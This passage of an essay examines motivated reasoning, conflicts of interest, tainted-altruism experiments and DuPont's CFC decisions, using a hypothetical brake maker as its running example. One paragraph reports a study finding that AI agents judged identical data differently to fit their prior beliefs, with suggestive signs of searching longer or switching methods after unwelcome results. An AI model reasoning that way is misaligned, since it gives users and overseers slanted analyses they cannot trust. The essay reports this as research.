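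They did not reject everything, though. They still rated the strong parts of the research above the weak parts, only not as highly as other readers did. Kunda found the same limit in a 1979 experiment on capital punishment. Supporters and opponents each criticised the study that went against them, for instance by saying its sample was too small. But before the researchers had supplied any criticisms, a single study moved both groups towards its conclusion, because people accept unwelcome evidence when they can find nothing wrong with it.

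Interest therefore shapes belief most easily where the evidence is ambiguous. The brake maker cannot convince itself of a false stopping distance if anyone with a test track can measure the true one. But a crash report may mention worn brakes, rain, speed and a driver looking at a phone, and somebody has to decide whether weak brakes caused the death.

Selective search can then mislead a company even if nobody lies. Suppose the true figure is low, and there are three reasonable ways to count these deaths, each with a 20% chance of giving an alarming figure. A maker that chooses one method in advance will get a false alarm 20% of the time. If it instead tries another method after each reassuring count and stops at the first alarming one, it will get a false alarm 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³, assuming the errors are independent). The engineers may have a respectable reason for each new attempt.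 A competitor that looks again after every alarming count will just as sincerely make the opposite mistake of accepting a falsely reassuring figure.

Interest can sometimes improve reasoning. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people had to estimate the chance that a particular car was green. People usually ignore how common green cars are, a serious error, but they used this information when the researchers asked them to answer as the green car company's lawyer. Kunda points out that they may have searched for a convenient rule or may have thought harder. Similarly, the brake maker may be the only organisation with much reason to count brake deaths, and it may find something real that nobody else was looking for.

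People can also easily mistake a difference in prior belief for motivated reasoning. Smokers were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but they may have already thought smoking was fairly safe. An engineer who has spent twenty years examining failed brakes may be right to read an unclear crash report differently from an economist.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tried to separate these two kinds of reasoning in AI systems, whose working steps are easier to record than a person's. Yang first measured which claims each of four AI agents considered more likely, then gave them identical data under different labels. In one task, the agents judged from 20,000 invented health records whether an exposure, labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or just "X", caused throat cancer. In this task and two others, the agents answered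 yes most often when the label fitted their earlier beliefs and least often when it did not.

Yang notes that an honest analyst with a strong prior belief and a biased analyst can reach the same conclusion from the same data. To tell them apart, one has to look at how they reached it, for example whether the analyst searches longer after an unwelcome result or changes methods to suit the answer. Yang found suggestive evidence of such behavior in some agents, most clearly in the cancer task. The same check works on a company such as the brake maker, whose records will show whether it reran only the counts that came out low.

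### Bargainers, debaters and paid advisers

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people's interests shape their beliefs or the other way around. A lawyer may be overconfident about a client's case because she is paid to argue it, or she may have taken the case because she already believed in it. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested how interest shapes sincere belief, using a lawsuit based on a real case in Texas. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two participants, one playing each side, read the same 27 pages of evidence, and both knew this. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and delay cost them both legal fees. If they failed, the defendant had to pay the amount set by a judge who had read the same material. That amount was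 $30,560, but the participants didn't know it. Before bargaining, each of them guessed the judge's award and earned a small reward if the guess was close. This gave them no reason to exaggerate, but in the early experiments the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, then varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the case. The others read the case and made their guesses first, and learned their side just before they bargained. Everyone had the same information and the same stakes when bargaining began. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes on the experiment, explains that the design relies on the idea that it is easier to take in information in a biased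 way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

The order made a large difference. Pairs who knew their sides while reading settled less often, and the gap between their guesses was about $25,500 wider, according to a table of earlier research in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), *Self-Persuasion*. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side early again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was much smaller, so its direction is more certain than its size. The effect on the guesses fell from 0.93 standard deviations in the original experiment to 0.39. One of Hippel and Hoeppner's statistical analyses even favoured the hypothesis of no effect on settlement, though they considered the replication successful overall.

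People can reduce this bias, though apparently not by knowing about it. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 for these pairs and $21,783 for the others. The pairs who made lists also spent about half as much on legal fees, and only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The researchers had earlier tried telling participants about the bias, but this had no effect. Participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune.

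These were students in an invented dispute, and people with more experience might do better. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also discusses a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, in which professional negotiators showed a similar bias about what was fair. Autor cautions that this study was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have been posturing.

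Schwardmann and colleagues used a more natural setting, international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign skilled speakers a side to argue and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments between 2019 and 2021, on 19 topics such as free movement within the European Union and the regulation of big technology companies. Just before each debate, they asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. They also asked which side would win in the other rooms, where other people were debating the same topic. Debaters could earn money for accurate answers.

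The two groups' factual beliefs did not differ before the debaters knew their topics and sides. After the 15 minutes, those arguing for the motion rated the statements that helped it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than those arguing against it did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Both sides had shifted by about the same amount from the views of the judges, who had no side. Hearing the opposing case for an hour did not clearly narrow either gap, although debaters could now list more arguments for the other side. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

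Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The more experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as the others on the factual questions, but no less when predicting who would win. The effects were modest, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies the researchers used for comparison. The third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed little sign of bias before the debate.

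None of these debaters would have gained money from the policies they defended. They only had to argue for them and wanted to argue well. So the finding applies to an unpaid road safety campaigner as well as to the brake maker's lobbyist.

In "Bribing the Self" (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen had people advise a client on which of two investments to choose, with a commission for recommending one of them. Some advisers learned about the commission before they assessed the investments, and others afterwards. In the 900-participant experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues summarise, the share of advisers who believed that the client would prefer the investment with the commission differed by about 34 percentage points between the two groups. Saccardo has suggested, in an account published by Carnegie Mellon University, that financial advisers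 would deceive themselves less if they learned about commissions later and had less room for interpretation.

Advisers may also act on these beliefs with their own money. In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, also covered in the same table, people who had received a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than people who had not. The experiment had only 99 participants, but the advisers seem to have believed their own advice, since lying to clients would not easily explain what they chose for themselves.

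### Are people responsible for a bias they cannot see?

Clifford blames the shipowner for "knowingly and willingly" working himself into his belief by pushing away the doubts he had felt. The bargainers, by contrast, read the evidence, believed they were being fair, and tried to guess correctly. The philosopher Jon Ellis and others have asked what this kind of motivated reasoning means for the ethics of belief. It seems unfair to blame people for a bias they cannot detect, and the experiments suggest that they can't remove it just by trying, since neither a warning nor a larger prize for accuracy had much effect.

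But people do know about the bias in general. Judges at the online debating tournaments predicted a 7.7-point gap in confidence between debaters on the two sides, and the actual gap was 7.2. The bargainers who had been warned about the bias also knew of it, but they applied the warning only to other people.

A driver changing lanes is in a similar position. She cannot see her blind spot in the mirror, however hard she looks, but she is still responsible for turning her head because she knows that the blind spot exists and that turning works. Likewise, people are not to blame for having the bias, but they can be to blame for neglecting precautions against it. The shipowner could easily have taken one by sending for a shipwright.

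How much precaution to expect depends on how the belief will be used and what the believer can afford. Someone who overrates the brakes on his own new car needs no independent review, but a company that wants a law binding every other car maker should take much more care. A small charity campaigning for the same law may be unable to pay for a second count of the deaths, but it can say that nobody has checked the first.

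A company's conclusions can be biased even if every employee reasons well. The brake maker may hire engineers who already think brakes matter most, fund the studies that look promising, and send only the striking results to its directors. No single engineer is then at fault, but the directors are responsible because they decide whom to hire and which results to look at.

Listing the weaknesses of one's own case was an effective precaution for the business students, and a company can make the exercise harder to fake by giving the job to a critic. The brake maker could pay an engineer from a competitor to attack its count and agree to publish whatever the engineer writes. It should make this arrangement before the count begins. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others, but only if they knew this before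 they saw the evidence.

Committing to a test in advance deals with selective search. The maker would write down which crashes it will count, how it will treat the doubtful ones, and what result would make it drop the proposal. If it decides in January that fewer than 100 deaths would not justify a new law, it will find it awkward to argue in June that 60 deaths do. An insincere company could still choose a test it knows it will pass, so the commitment means more when somebody else helps choose the test.

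Often the best course is to let other people judge. The maker could remove any mention of its campaign from the crash reports and give them to people who gain nothing from the answer and don't know which answer the maker wants. This follows from the bargaining and advice experiments, where people did better if they assessed the evidence before they learned which side they were on. It also answers Clifford's worry that a man who wants to believe his ship is sound cannot inspect her fairly, because he can still send someone else. The outsiders will have interests too, and a consultant who hopes for more work from the maker may guess what it would like to hear.

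### Is your own interest a reason to doubt your belief?

Suppose the director applies this research to himself, as the bargainers failed to do. He is 90% sure that weak brakes kill about 400 people a year, and he notices that his company profits if this is true. He should probably become less confident, because his own judgement is open to the same doubt as an interested witness's testimony.

Suppose the director initially thought the claim 50% likely to be true, then read the crash reports and was persuaded. An impartial reader might be persuaded 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so one who also started at 50% and was persuaded should be 90% confident. Because the director has a stake in the answer, he might be persuaded 95% of the time if the claim were true and 38% of the time if it were false. He is then only 2.5 times as likely to be persuaded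 if the claim is true as if it is false, so he should be about 71% confident.

His confidence stays above his initial 50% because a stake weakens the evidence without reversing it, as with an interested witness. In the debating study, the correct answer to the factual questions favoured each side about half the time. Many of the debaters who convinced themselves of a convenient answer were therefore right.

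The size of the drop depends on the case. If the average result from the debating tournaments applied to the director, he would need to correct by only 3 or 4 percentage points. The bargaining and advice experiments suggest larger corrections. He needs hardly any correction for a stopping distance that anyone can measure. If a hostile engineer has checked his figure of 400 and found nothing wrong, he shouldn't discount it again.

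It also matters whether the belief or the financial stake came first. Suppose an engineer at a public laboratory became convinced that weak brakes were killing people, and founded a brake company as a result. Her profits cannot explain why she first believed this, but they may explain why she still believes it ten years later, after two disappointing studies. We should therefore ask how she has treated the evidence since she acquired the stake.

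The argument justifies large corrections only where someone has a strong interest in a belief and the evidence is ambiguous and unexamined by anyone else. Some interests are weaker than that, and some beliefs have survived more checking. This answers the objection that if interest is a reason for doubt, perhaps nobody should be confident about anything. The objection rests on the fact that everyone has some interest in their own opinions, including academics with a reputation to protect and campaigners whose friends all agree with them.

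A more practical worry is that only conscientious people will take the advice. If the brake maker's careful director lowers his estimate and a careless competitor does not, legislators will hear a hesitant warning and a confident denial, and may well believe the denial. Legislators therefore have to correct for self-interest themselves, on both sides.

People who profit from denying a danger have the same reason to doubt their beliefs. The shipowner was one of them, since he saved money by believing that his ship was safe, and so were Kunda's coffee drinkers. If the competitor is 90% sure that weak brakes kill nobody, and has the same kind of stake as the director, his confidence should also fall to about 71%. That leaves a 29% chance that the brakes kill 400 people a year, or about 115 expected deaths, compared with about 285 under the director's corrected estimate. Either figure could justify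 a cheap standard, but neither settles whether an expensive one is worth it. Both men should therefore want a better count before the vote. Similarly, if the shipowner had admitted even a 29% chance that his ship was rotten, he would have had to keep her in port until someone had looked at the hull.

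## The profitable charity: experiments on judging mixed motives

A financial stake can distort the judgement of the person who holds it, and it also changes how others judge that person. Daniel Pallotta's company, Pallotta Teamworks, ran large fundraising events for causes such as AIDS and breast cancer research, and raised more than $305 million for charity in nine years. But the company was for-profit, and Pallotta earned nearly $400,000 a year. The public protested when it learned this, and the company soon collapsed. Pallotta said that donations from one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

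*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) takes these figures from a 2008 newspaper column. The last one needs some caution, since Pallotta had an interest in showing how much the charities lost without him. His $400,000 a year for nine years comes to $3.6 million, or about 1.2% of the money raised, which is a reply to critics who might object that his share was too large. The company may have kept more than $3.6 million, but Pallotta reported a drop of $60 million at a single event.

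Newman and Cain suspected that people object to making money from charity even when the charity loses nothing, and they ran four experiments to test this.

### From the homeless shelter to the Gap

In the first experiment, 162 adults recruited online judged a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace because he wants to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. In both stories he does the job well. On a scale from 1 to 9, the first group rated his morality at 4.75 and the second at 5.62. People thought worse of him when he helped the homeless, even though his motive was the same. In this *tainted-altruism effect*, people can judge a good deed that profits the doer more harshly than a selfish act that does no good.

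A third group read both stories, and the gap nearly disappeared (5.11 and 5.33). These readers also rated the shelter work as more beneficial than the coffee shop work (6.46 against 4.90), while people who had read only one story gave the two jobs similar scores for benefit. The harsher judgement of the man at the shelter therefore seems to depend partly on having nobody to compare him to.

Newman and Cain then measured how much people would give up to avoid enriching someone through charity. They asked 93 people to choose between two fundraisers. "Daniel P." took 5% of what he raised, and his competitor charged a flat $10,000. In one choice, Daniel would raise $1.1 million and earn $55,000, while the competitor would raise $1 million. Some participants imagined running a charity and others a corporation looking for investors, but the sums were identical. On average, those running the charity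 passed up $173,470 before they would hire Daniel, and those running the corporation passed up $59,090. Participants also rated Daniel as less moral when he worked for the charity (5.53 against 6.24). The corporate group was also reluctant to pay him more, so only part of the charity's loss reflects a special dislike of profit from good causes.

The third experiment tested whether reminding people of the alternative would change how they judged a profitable donation. Its 145 participants read about Mulberry, a department store owner who wants good publicity. In one version he gives millions of dollars to charity, and in the other he spends the same amount on advertising. Participants who read only this rated him 5.70 when he donated and 6.34 when he advertised, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other participants were also told what he could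 have done instead. Those who read about the donation were reminded that he could have bought advertising, which would have given charity nothing, and those who read about the advertising were reminded that he could have donated the money. With these reminders, participants rated him higher when he donated (6.53) than when he advertised (5.49).

Newman and Cain concluded that people judge the two men by different standards. People can easily imagine a charitable deed done without profit, so someone who profits from charity looks worse by comparison. Nothing brings charity to mind when someone is only selfish, so people compare him with ordinary business and find nothing wrong. The reminder works by swapping these comparisons.

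The last experiment used a real campaign. In 2006 the clothing company Gap pledged half its profits from certain products, sold under the name (RED), to fight diseases such as HIV/AIDS and malaria. The researchers divided 206 people into four groups and gave each group one more piece of information than the group before it:

| What the group read | Liking for Gap | Morality of Gap |
|---|---|---|
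| General facts about the company | 5.74 | 5.86 |
| Also that half the (RED) profits went to charity | 5.91 | 7.12 |
| Also that Gap kept the other half | 5.16 | 5.93 |
| Also that Gap did not have to give anything | 5.83 | 6.91 |

Anyone who knows that Gap gives away half of a profit can work out that it keeps the other half. Stating this still removed almost all the moral credit Gap had earned from the campaign, and pointing out that Gap could have given nothing restored most of it. But mentioning the profit did not make Gap seem less moral than it would have seemed with no campaign. Only participants' liking for Gap fell below its no-campaign level, and the researchers tested that drop against the other three groups combined. The experiment therefore shows that profit can cancel the credit for a good deed, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do better to give nothing.

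### Replications, and companies that profit from going green

The original samples were small, but the findings have held up. *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Mulberry and Daniel P. experiments with 501 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. The gap between the two Mulberrys was more than twice as large as before (5.28 for the donor and 6.76 for the advertiser), and the reminder reversed it again. Daniel also scored lower when he worked for a charity. The researchers excluded 30% of participants from the Daniel experiment for failing a comprehension check or choosing inconsistently, but including them gave much the same result. FORRT's *Tainted Altruism*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists this success and no failures.

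Tamar Makov and George Newman studied mixed motives in environmental business in 2016. Collins's *Environmentally Conscious Advertising Can Backfire* describes two of their experiments on the outdoor clothing company Patagonia. In one, 463 people saw a real Patagonia advertisement that either urged customers to consume less ("Don't buy this jacket") or used an ordinary slogan. They also saw an invented newspaper article describing gains in either the company's profits or its reputation. Patagonia scored 5.4 out of 9 when the plea to consume less appeared with news of higher profits, and between 6 and 6.3 otherwise. In the other experiment, 123 people read about both Patagonia's profits and its environmental work. They rated the company lower if they read about the profits first, although everyone read the same facts.

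Makov and Newman also tested a story about a phone company that collected customers' old phones and resold them at a profit. People thought less of the company when the story presented the scheme as an environmental programme than when it presented the scheme as a business opportunity. The researchers concluded that environmental language makes people expect selflessness, so any profit disappoints them.

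### Is the problem profit or pretence?

Readers of the phone story may instead have objected to a broken promise, since the environmental version said that the company had collected the phones for recycling and then resold most of them. *Deception aversion, communal norm violation and consumer responses to prosocial initiatives* (Isoni, 2023) tests this idea. In a study of 285 Americans, the company scored 6.43 in the business version and 5.33 in the environmental one, much as before. It scored 6.64 in a third version, where it had the same environmental aim but was open about the resale. Another study, of 1,007 people, varied deception and profit separately. Deception lowered the company's average rating from 6.62 to 4.75, while profit lowered it only from 5.79 to 5.59, a difference that could easily have been chance.

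Pretence could also explain the earlier results. Mulberry's gift looks generous until readers learn why he made it, whereas an advertising campaign is plainly not a gift. When Alcala and colleagues asked how deceptive Mulberry was, participants scored him higher as a donor (5.06) than as an advertiser (3.36).

Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, tested this explanation on the shelter story with 798 Americans. In the original versions, the volunteer scored 4.63 at the shelter and 5.33 at the coffee shop, which is the usual result. In two new versions, the volunteer tells the woman before he starts that he is only there because he wants to date her, and the scores were almost identical, at 5.07 and 5.09. Honesty raised his rating at the shelter and, if anything, lowered it at the coffee shop, so people were not simply rewarding him for being frank.

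Hafenbrädl theorizes that people reserve praise, status and trust for those who sacrifice something to do good. Someone who collects these rewards without a sacrifice seems to be cheating, which is worse than never having asked for them. This would also explain why people compare Mulberry the donor with a true altruist, because he appears to claim to be one.

In another experiment, 601 people judged a resort owner who cares only about money. He scored 6.53 if he cleaned up a local beach and advertised it, but 6.98 if he cleaned it and kept quiet. He scored 7.15 if he renovated his kitchen instead, which was not reliably different from his score for the quiet clean-up. Another 1,195 people judged the owner of a small drug company who was asking investors for a loan. She expected to make $7 million from a new drug and planned to give it free to poor people abroad, saving thousands of lives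 a year. When she told the investors about the free drugs but not the profit, she scored 6.32 for morality. An owner who planned no free drugs scored 7.45, and one who told the investors about both the free drugs and the profit scored 7.99.

People also judge doing good only for the money differently from doing good and making money as well. Alempaki, Isoni and Read (2023), in *Tainted nudge*, ran seven experiments on organisations that steer people towards better choices without restricting them. In one, a university makes its standard student dinners healthier because it cares about students' health. People rated this as less moral if the change also saved money that went towards higher salaries for senior administrators, but they still rated it well above a change made only to fund those salaries.

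Two of the experiments, with 2,337 people, were partly modelled on the Gap study. Some participants read about an investment company that gave half the profits from a retirement plan to charity and kept the rest. They rated it far above a company that simply made the profit. Alempaki and colleagues decline to call this a failed replication, because the Gap study left readers to guess the company's motive and had no comparison with a venture run purely for profit. The results are easy to reconcile if motive matters, because the man at the shelter and the store owner did good only to get something else, while the investment company wanted to help and also profited.

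Even outright deception did not reliably produce the tainted-altruism effect in these experiments. When a university or hospital claimed to care about health but wanted only to save money or raise salaries, people usually judged it about as moral as one that admitted its real aim. They gave the deceptive institution no credit for the healthier food, but seldom judged it worse than the honest one.

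If these findings carry over to safety campaigns, the brake maker will lose some goodwill because it profits from the 36-metre standard. It could lose much more if it claims to be acting only for the public and a journalist then finds its sales forecasts. It would do better to say at the start that the law would bring it customers.

### Arguing against one's own interest

Audiences are also more easily persuaded by people who seem to have nothing to gain, as Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Students read a newspaper interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power the courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more, which was against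 his own interest.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken argued in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978) that listeners ask themselves why a speaker is taking a position. In their experiment, people read a speech that attacked a company for polluting a river. If the speaker was an environmentalist, or was addressing environmentalists, readers could attribute the speech to the speaker's sympathies or a wish to please the audience. Those explanations did not fit a speaker who had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters, and readers thought that speaker less biased and were more persuaded, although the arguments were the same.

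When one cannot check a claim, it is often reasonable to give it more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest. If a competitor whose own cars need 45 metres to stop says that the brake standard would save lives, its word should count for more than the brake maker's, because it would be unlikely to say so if it believed otherwise. But this method depends on knowing the speaker's interests. The competitor may be about to launch better brakes, or may hope that supporting this bill will prevent a harsher one. The criminal who praises tough courts may have a parole hearing next month. Speakers who know that audiences trust people who argue against their own interest also have a reason to appear to be doing so.

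### When disclosure makes advice worse

Telling the audience about a conflict of interest may protect the speaker's reputation, as the shelter and phone experiments suggest, but it does not necessarily leave listeners better informed. Daylian Cain, who worked on the tainted-altruism experiments, had earlier studied this problem with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

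In their experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in several jars and earned more for accuracy. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but each received advice from someone who had been able to look closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the estimators whose advisers were paid more for high estimates knew about this arrangement.

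Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

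The researchers offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice have a reason to compensate by exaggerating, and they may also feel freer to do so once listeners have had fair warning. Listeners know that the advice is biased but not by how much, and an inflated number still raises their estimates.

The same thing could happen with the brake maker's figure. Suppose weak brakes kill 400 people a year. If the maker hid its interest, it might claim 450, and legislators might routinely take off 10%, leaving 405. If it disclosed its interest, it might claim 550. Legislators who then doubled their discount to 20% would arrive at 440, which is further from the truth.

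The experiment involved strangers with no reputation to protect and estimators who could not examine the jars themselves. A company that testifies every year has more to lose than those strangers did if someone catches it exaggerating. The brake maker should still disclose its interest to legislators, but it should also release the crash records so that they do not have to guess how much to discount its claims. The oil industry's support for a carbon tax illustrates the separate problem of how far an interested party's support should change anyone's mind.

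### Are the audiences right?

Hafenbrädl considers the harsh view of self-interested do-gooders sensible rather than biased. The reasoning is that people who sacrifice something to help are more likely to help again when they have nothing to gain, so it makes sense to save praise and trust for them. This is plausible, but the experiments measure participants' beliefs about other people, and those beliefs can be wrong. In one experiment, 1,522 people played a game for real money. Each could send part of 30 cents to a partner, the researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Some partners had given money to charity only after being offered a bonus for doing so. If such a partner announced the gift but left out the bonus, people sent 5.6 cents less than they had planned to before learning anything about their partner. If the partner admitted to the bonus,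 they sent 2.6 cents less. These amounts show how much people trusted each kind of partner, but testing whether they were right would require comparing how much each kind returned.

Some of the judgements are open to doubt. In the Mulberry experiment, one group thought the donor worse than the advertiser and another thought him better, and the only difference was a reminder of something any adult knows. The two rankings cannot both be correct, and averaging the ratings does not show which one is. The order of the facts about Patagonia should not have mattered either. Kant would deny moral worth to both the volunteer at the shelter and the one at the coffee shop, which is no reason to rank the first below the second. Someone could defend that ranking by saying that the man at the shelter is more of a fraud, but that is an ethical argument, and its merit does not depend on whether the participants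 agreed with it.

The penalty sometimes persists when people compare cases side by side. It disappeared in the original shelter experiment, but Hafenbrädl also asked 401 people to judge a series of people, some of whom did good deeds to win praise, popularity, trust or status. About three quarters of participants gave these people lower average ratings than others who had merely bought books or gone for a hike. So the penalty is not just a mistake that people correct once they can compare cases.

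None of these experiments tested a company that warned of a danger or asked for a safety law. Participants knew that the beach was cleaner and that the charity had its money. People who hear the brake maker do not know how many people weak brakes kill, so they have to decide whether to believe the company as well as whether to admire it. Distrust could therefore do more damage to a good safety policy than it did to the good deeds in these stories, but it could also protect the public from a false alarm.

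People sometimes judge a policy separately from its sponsor. In one experiment by Alempaki and colleagues, a university switched to cheaper dinners to raise its administrators' salaries. The new dinners happened to be healthier, and the university falsely claimed that this was why it had chosen them. Participants thought it less honest than a university that switched to dinners with no health benefit and admitted it was doing so to save money. But they were more willing to support the first university's change, presumably because its students would eat better.

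## DuPont and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

Participants in those experiments judged a company from a paragraph or two, but the American chemical company DuPont has a decades-long record. It resisted controls on one of its most successful products for more than ten years, then backed a worldwide limit from which it expected to profit. Historians still disagree about why it changed its position.

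DuPont sold a family of chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, under the name Freon. They were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with the help of DuPont officials.

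In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, and that the chlorine converts ozone there into oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and losing it would cause more skin cancer and crop damage.

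DuPont helped pay for academic research on the theory and asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results. In 1975 it pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The pledge left DuPont to decide what counted as credible. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, cites a trade magazine from the summer of 1975 in which DuPont's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

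Consumers reacted faster than the research advanced. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975, others followed, and American regulators then phased out most aerosol uses. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences forecast a 16% loss of ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls. DuPont helped to organise an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them. The pressure soon faded, because the Academy lowered its forecast to between 2% and 4% and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont, which had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), then ended the search.

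### From a freeze to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was larger and faster than anyone had predicted, and scientists could not yet say whether CFCs had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of growing CFC sales and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

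DuPont announced its new position in September 1986. It maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but conceded that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. The company therefore supported a worldwide limit under a United Nations treaty. It added that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years, given the necessary incentives.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, well beyond a freeze. DuPont had wanted a slower transition. According to Greenpeace's case study, its chairman was still rejecting dramatic cuts in a letter dated 4 March 1988. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists on which McFarland was the only industry member, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24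 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to end production by 2000.

### Why did DuPont change its position?

DuPont said it acted because of the science. A company witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the 1988 decision during the week it was made. This testimony deserves some skepticism because the company was describing its own motives and had an interest in how they were seen, but the record supports part of it. In both 1986 and 1988, DuPont adopted its own scientists' recommendations within weeks or days of their analysis.

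New science cannot fully explain DuPont's change of position. The company had resisted controls in 1980, when the official forecast of ozone loss was worse than later ones. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the science was still speculative during the treaty negotiations. DuPont may have been alarmed by the ozone hole and the renewed growth in CFC sales, but it also had commercial reasons to support controls.

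One reason for DuPont to support a treaty was the danger of rules that applied only in the United States. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American aerosol phase-out, while European companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for spray cans. The phase-out also left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. By 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating, and Steed expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and DuPont's statement openly mentioned "significant trade and economic equity questions". Its support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

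Fear of lawsuits is harder to document as a motive, and Maxwell and Briscoe's detailed account of the decision does not mention liability. Still, DuPont might well have worried about being sued by skin cancer patients, because it had promised to stop selling CFCs if there was good evidence against them, then kept selling them after its own scientists forecast harm.

They give most weight to DuPont's hope of selling substitutes. Ordinary CFCs earned the company little, and large customers demanded big discounts. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and they were hard to make, so few competitors could follow. But nobody would pay such prices while CFCs were available. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A legal limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes.

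The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., quoted in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), added some evidence for this view. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after governments signed the treaty. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of a "billion-pound market", presumably by weight.

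Some observers have suggested that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents on CFCs had expired. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the expired patents had no influence. Their denial proves little, but CFCs were already a commodity made by several competitors, so by 1986 DuPont had no CFC monopoly to replace.

Edward Parson, who wrote the 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, rejects the view that profit explains why the industry accepted a limit on CFCs in 1986. In a summary of his research in Grist's *no ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Parson says DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years to develop. DuPont then stopped working on them, so it had nothing new to report at an EPA workshop in mid-1986. Parson thinks the industry accepted a mild limit that year because of the evidence of risk, and "not a bit"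 because alternatives were available. When negotiators turned to a 50% cut, DuPont and other American producers protested that they had not agreed to that. The main technical breakthroughs began in early 1988.

Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper whose authors interviewed ICI executives and, in Parson's view, uncritically repeated what they heard. The description matches a paper by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. ICI competed with DuPont, so its executives had a stake in the story too. Maxwell and Briscoe were more careful in 1997, reporting that European producers had feared a breakthrough and crediting DuPont with only limited progress.

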